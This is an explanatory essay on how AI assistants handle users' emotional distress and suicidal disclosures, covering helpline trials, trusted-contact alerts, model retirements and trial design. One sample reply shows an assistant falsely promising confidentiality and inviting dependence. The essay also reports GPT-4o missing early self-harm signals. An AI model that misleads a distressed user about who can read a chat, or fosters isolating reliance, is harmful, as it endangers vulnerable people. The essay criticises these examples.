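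Several hours later, those offered the answers reported 23% more use of crisis services in relative terms, but only 41% of participants replied to the follow-up. One of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

The second trial was less encouraging. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2024), Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues randomly assigned 1,222 visitors to a Dutch helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little interest in contacting it. Some read a friendly message that addressed their particular worry, with quotations from counsellors and a past caller, and others read the usual advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those shown the friendly message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those shown the usual advice. Chance could easily explain the difference.

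Both results could be right, because the Koko team asked people what they had done by the next day, while the Dutch team recorded what visitors clicked on immediately. The Dutch visitors had also already found a helpline's website. On present evidence, answering people's worries may help and takes almost no effort.

Neither trial tested a full warm referral, in which the helper stays with the person until they reach someone. An assistant could do something similar by helping the user choose between a call and a text, drafting the first sentence and asking afterwards whether anyone answered. A fair target would be well below 100%, since only 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers whom an American crisis line referred to mental health care went on to use it, according to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review.

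Alerts to a trusted contact bring in another person even if the user doesn't call anyone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the version for adults, which began in May. The user nominates one adult, who has to accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

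This provides some of the follow-up that assistants lack, and the user agreed to it in advance. OpenAI gave no results when it launched the feature. The feature can't help someone who has nobody to nominate, and an hour may be too long in an emergency. The woman with the wine-stained carpet may have nominated her partner. Some users will also avoid the subject once they know it could lead to an alert, so a developer should count them as well as the alerts that lead to help.

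### Breaks, session limits and chosen personalities

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use. A break might stop a conversation from taking up the evening, much as the fixed hour limits a therapy session. The heaviest users fared worst in the MIT trial, but that doesn't show that shorter sessions would have helped them. OpenAI reports no results for its break suggestions.

A firm limit on use can cut off someone in crisis. A journalist for Crisis Now tested Claude by writing that she was suicidal and needed help right now, and received a notice that she had reached her message limit. That limit existed to ration computing, but one meant to prevent dependence would have the same effect on a person in danger. Any limit therefore needs an exemption for crises, and ideally a warning before it applies, so that nobody loses the conversation halfway through a disclosure.

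Letting users choose a personality addresses a different problem, that no single manner suits everyone. In Castiello's third experiment, 64% of participants preferred a chatbot that mirrored their own personality. The others preferred its opposite, and the researchers couldn't predict who would prefer which. UX Magazine concludes that designers should let people set the tone instead of guessing.

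But people may choose a chatbot style that isn't good for them. In the first experiment, the more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to a chatbot that wrote like an anxious person, and people's messages became more negative when they talked to it. The research used short conversations with paid volunteers and didn't test adjustable settings or lasting harm. A sensible compromise would let users adjust warmth, humour and response length while keeping the assistant's behaviour in a crisis the same under every setting.

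### When a personality disappears

People who have grown fond of an assistant can also lose it suddenly. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes, in translation, a Japanese user who compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. In about 27% of them, the writer expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in 13% the writer described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wished they had been able to say goodbye. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how many people felt this way.

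*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger study in which Julian De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts. The posts came from the 30 days before and after two changes, the arrival of GPT-5 and Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. Negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, 15% for ChatGPT and 20% for Replika also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Software can't diagnose people by counting such words, and people who post about chatbots are likely to be heavier users than most.

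In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and the protests returned. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies out of 10.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
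|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the newest model was better at noticing danger and worse at holding back advice. The users may still have been right about the tone, because Keeman and Keeman told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in how the models behave without that instruction. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the main GPT-5. Keeman and Keeman work for a company that assesses chatbots.

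The crisis-detection scores are a good reason not to keep a model just because people love it. In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

A company can still handle the change better. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These would respect users' wish to choose, which came up often in the protests. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships end. It isn't known how much the kind of notice therapists give would reduce users' grief over a model, but an inexpensive study could test this.

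### What companies ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to offer emotional support without becoming anyone's only source of it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the published rules for its models, OpenAI tells them to support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude allows the assistant to support someone who relies on it emotionally, while helping that person find other support. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test could separate a useful habit from dependence, but it is hard to apply during a chat.

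After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, and it limited them to two hours a day until the ban took effect. The ban removes the risk on that service, but some teenagers will have lost a companion or moved to a service with fewer protections.

Companies have published more about their assistants' replies than about what happens to users. OpenAI, for example, reported better scores for ChatGPT's replies about emotional reliance, but those scores don't measure whether anyone came to rely on ChatGPT less.

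### One message and three replies

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to make an email to her manager sound less angry, then adds that it hardly matters because she has stopped seeing the point of living. Here are three possible replies.

- **Cold:** "Here is a more polite version of your email. I can't help with personal crises. Please contact a mental health professional."
- **Warm and probing:** "Oh, I'm heartbroken to hear that. You mean so much to me. When did you start feeling this way? Has anyone hurt you? Tell me everything. It stays between us, and I'll always be here."
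- **Warm with limits:** "I'm glad you told me, and the email can wait. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself? If you might act on them now, please call emergency services. In the US, you can also call or text 988 at any hour. I'm an AI and can't check on you tomorrow, but I can help you work out what to say to them, or to someone you trust. Is anyone with you?"

| Part of the capacity to respond | Cold | Warm and probing | Warm with limits |
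|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the disclosure | Yes, but treats it as outside its job | Notices the pain, not the possible danger | Yes, and asks what she means |
| Answering safely | Doesn't ask about suicide and may feel like rejection | Asks for painful history but not about present danger | Asks directly and gives urgent advice |
| Keeping it confidential | Says nothing | Makes a false promise | Says nothing |
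| Following up | None | Promises to be there but can't contact her | None, but says so |
| Referral | Names a kind of help, with no way to reach it | None | Gives a number and offers help using it |

The second reply is the most affectionate and probably the most dangerous. It might keep her talking, which has some value, but it could lead her to describe an assault to an assistant that has just misled her about who can read the chat. It also doesn't suggest anyone else she could turn to.

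Therapists would probably prefer the third reply. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), therapists objected to vague pleas such as "please don't do that", and wanted chatbots to assess the risk, be more directive and connect people to crisis services. The third reply does most of this, but it doesn't cover confidentiality or follow-up. The company could add a link to an explanation of who may read the conversation, or an alert to someone she had already chosen.

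How the assistant responds to her next message matters just as much. If she says she only meant that she hates her job, the assistant could accept this and return to the email, while leaving room for her to say more. In the Koko trial, 41% of people who had denied being in crisis and who answered the follow-up later reported using crisis services. If she says yes, the assistant should stay in the conversation and keep inviting her to talk, which OLMo mostly failed to do.

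### How to tell whether a change works

Developers can't learn much from asking users to rate a chat. In the Dutch trial, the tailored message made people more satisfied and more likely to say they would contact the helpline later, but no more likely to click through. Users might also give the warm and probing reply a top rating.

A better test would randomly assign consenting adults to one of two versions for two or three months. Both versions would first have to meet a minimum standard of safety, since nobody should get a dangerous reply for the sake of an experiment. The developer would then measure four things:

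- **Disclosure:** Clinicians who don't know which version a person used rate how serious the disclosures are, instead of counting words.
- **Safety of the reply:** They score every reply in order, because an average over the conversation can hide a failure like GPT-4o's with the self-harming teenager.
- **Use of referral:** Researchers ask a few days later whether the person reached anyone and whether it helped.
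- **Reliance:** Every few weeks, they ask about sleep, contact with friends and other care, and whether the person could comfortably stop using the assistant.

The developer should compare everyone assigned to each version, not only those who disclosed something. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 people assigned to the cooler version tell it about suicidal thoughts and 5 of them reach help, while 20 of every 10,000 tell the warmer version and 8 reach help. The warmer version's success rate is lower, at 40% instead of 50%, but three more people got help. However, 12 people who confided in the warmer version did not reach help, compared with 5 for the cooler one, and the developer would need to find out what happened to them.

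Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of people in a crisis now contact a service and the developer hopes to raise this to 25%, the usual formula for comparing two proportions (with an 80% chance of detecting the change) gives the number needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

If only 41% answered the follow-up, as in the Koko trial, the developer would need about 5,300 people in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so finding that many in one week would take about 3.5 million users. That is less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A smaller company would have to run the trial for longer or pool its results with others.
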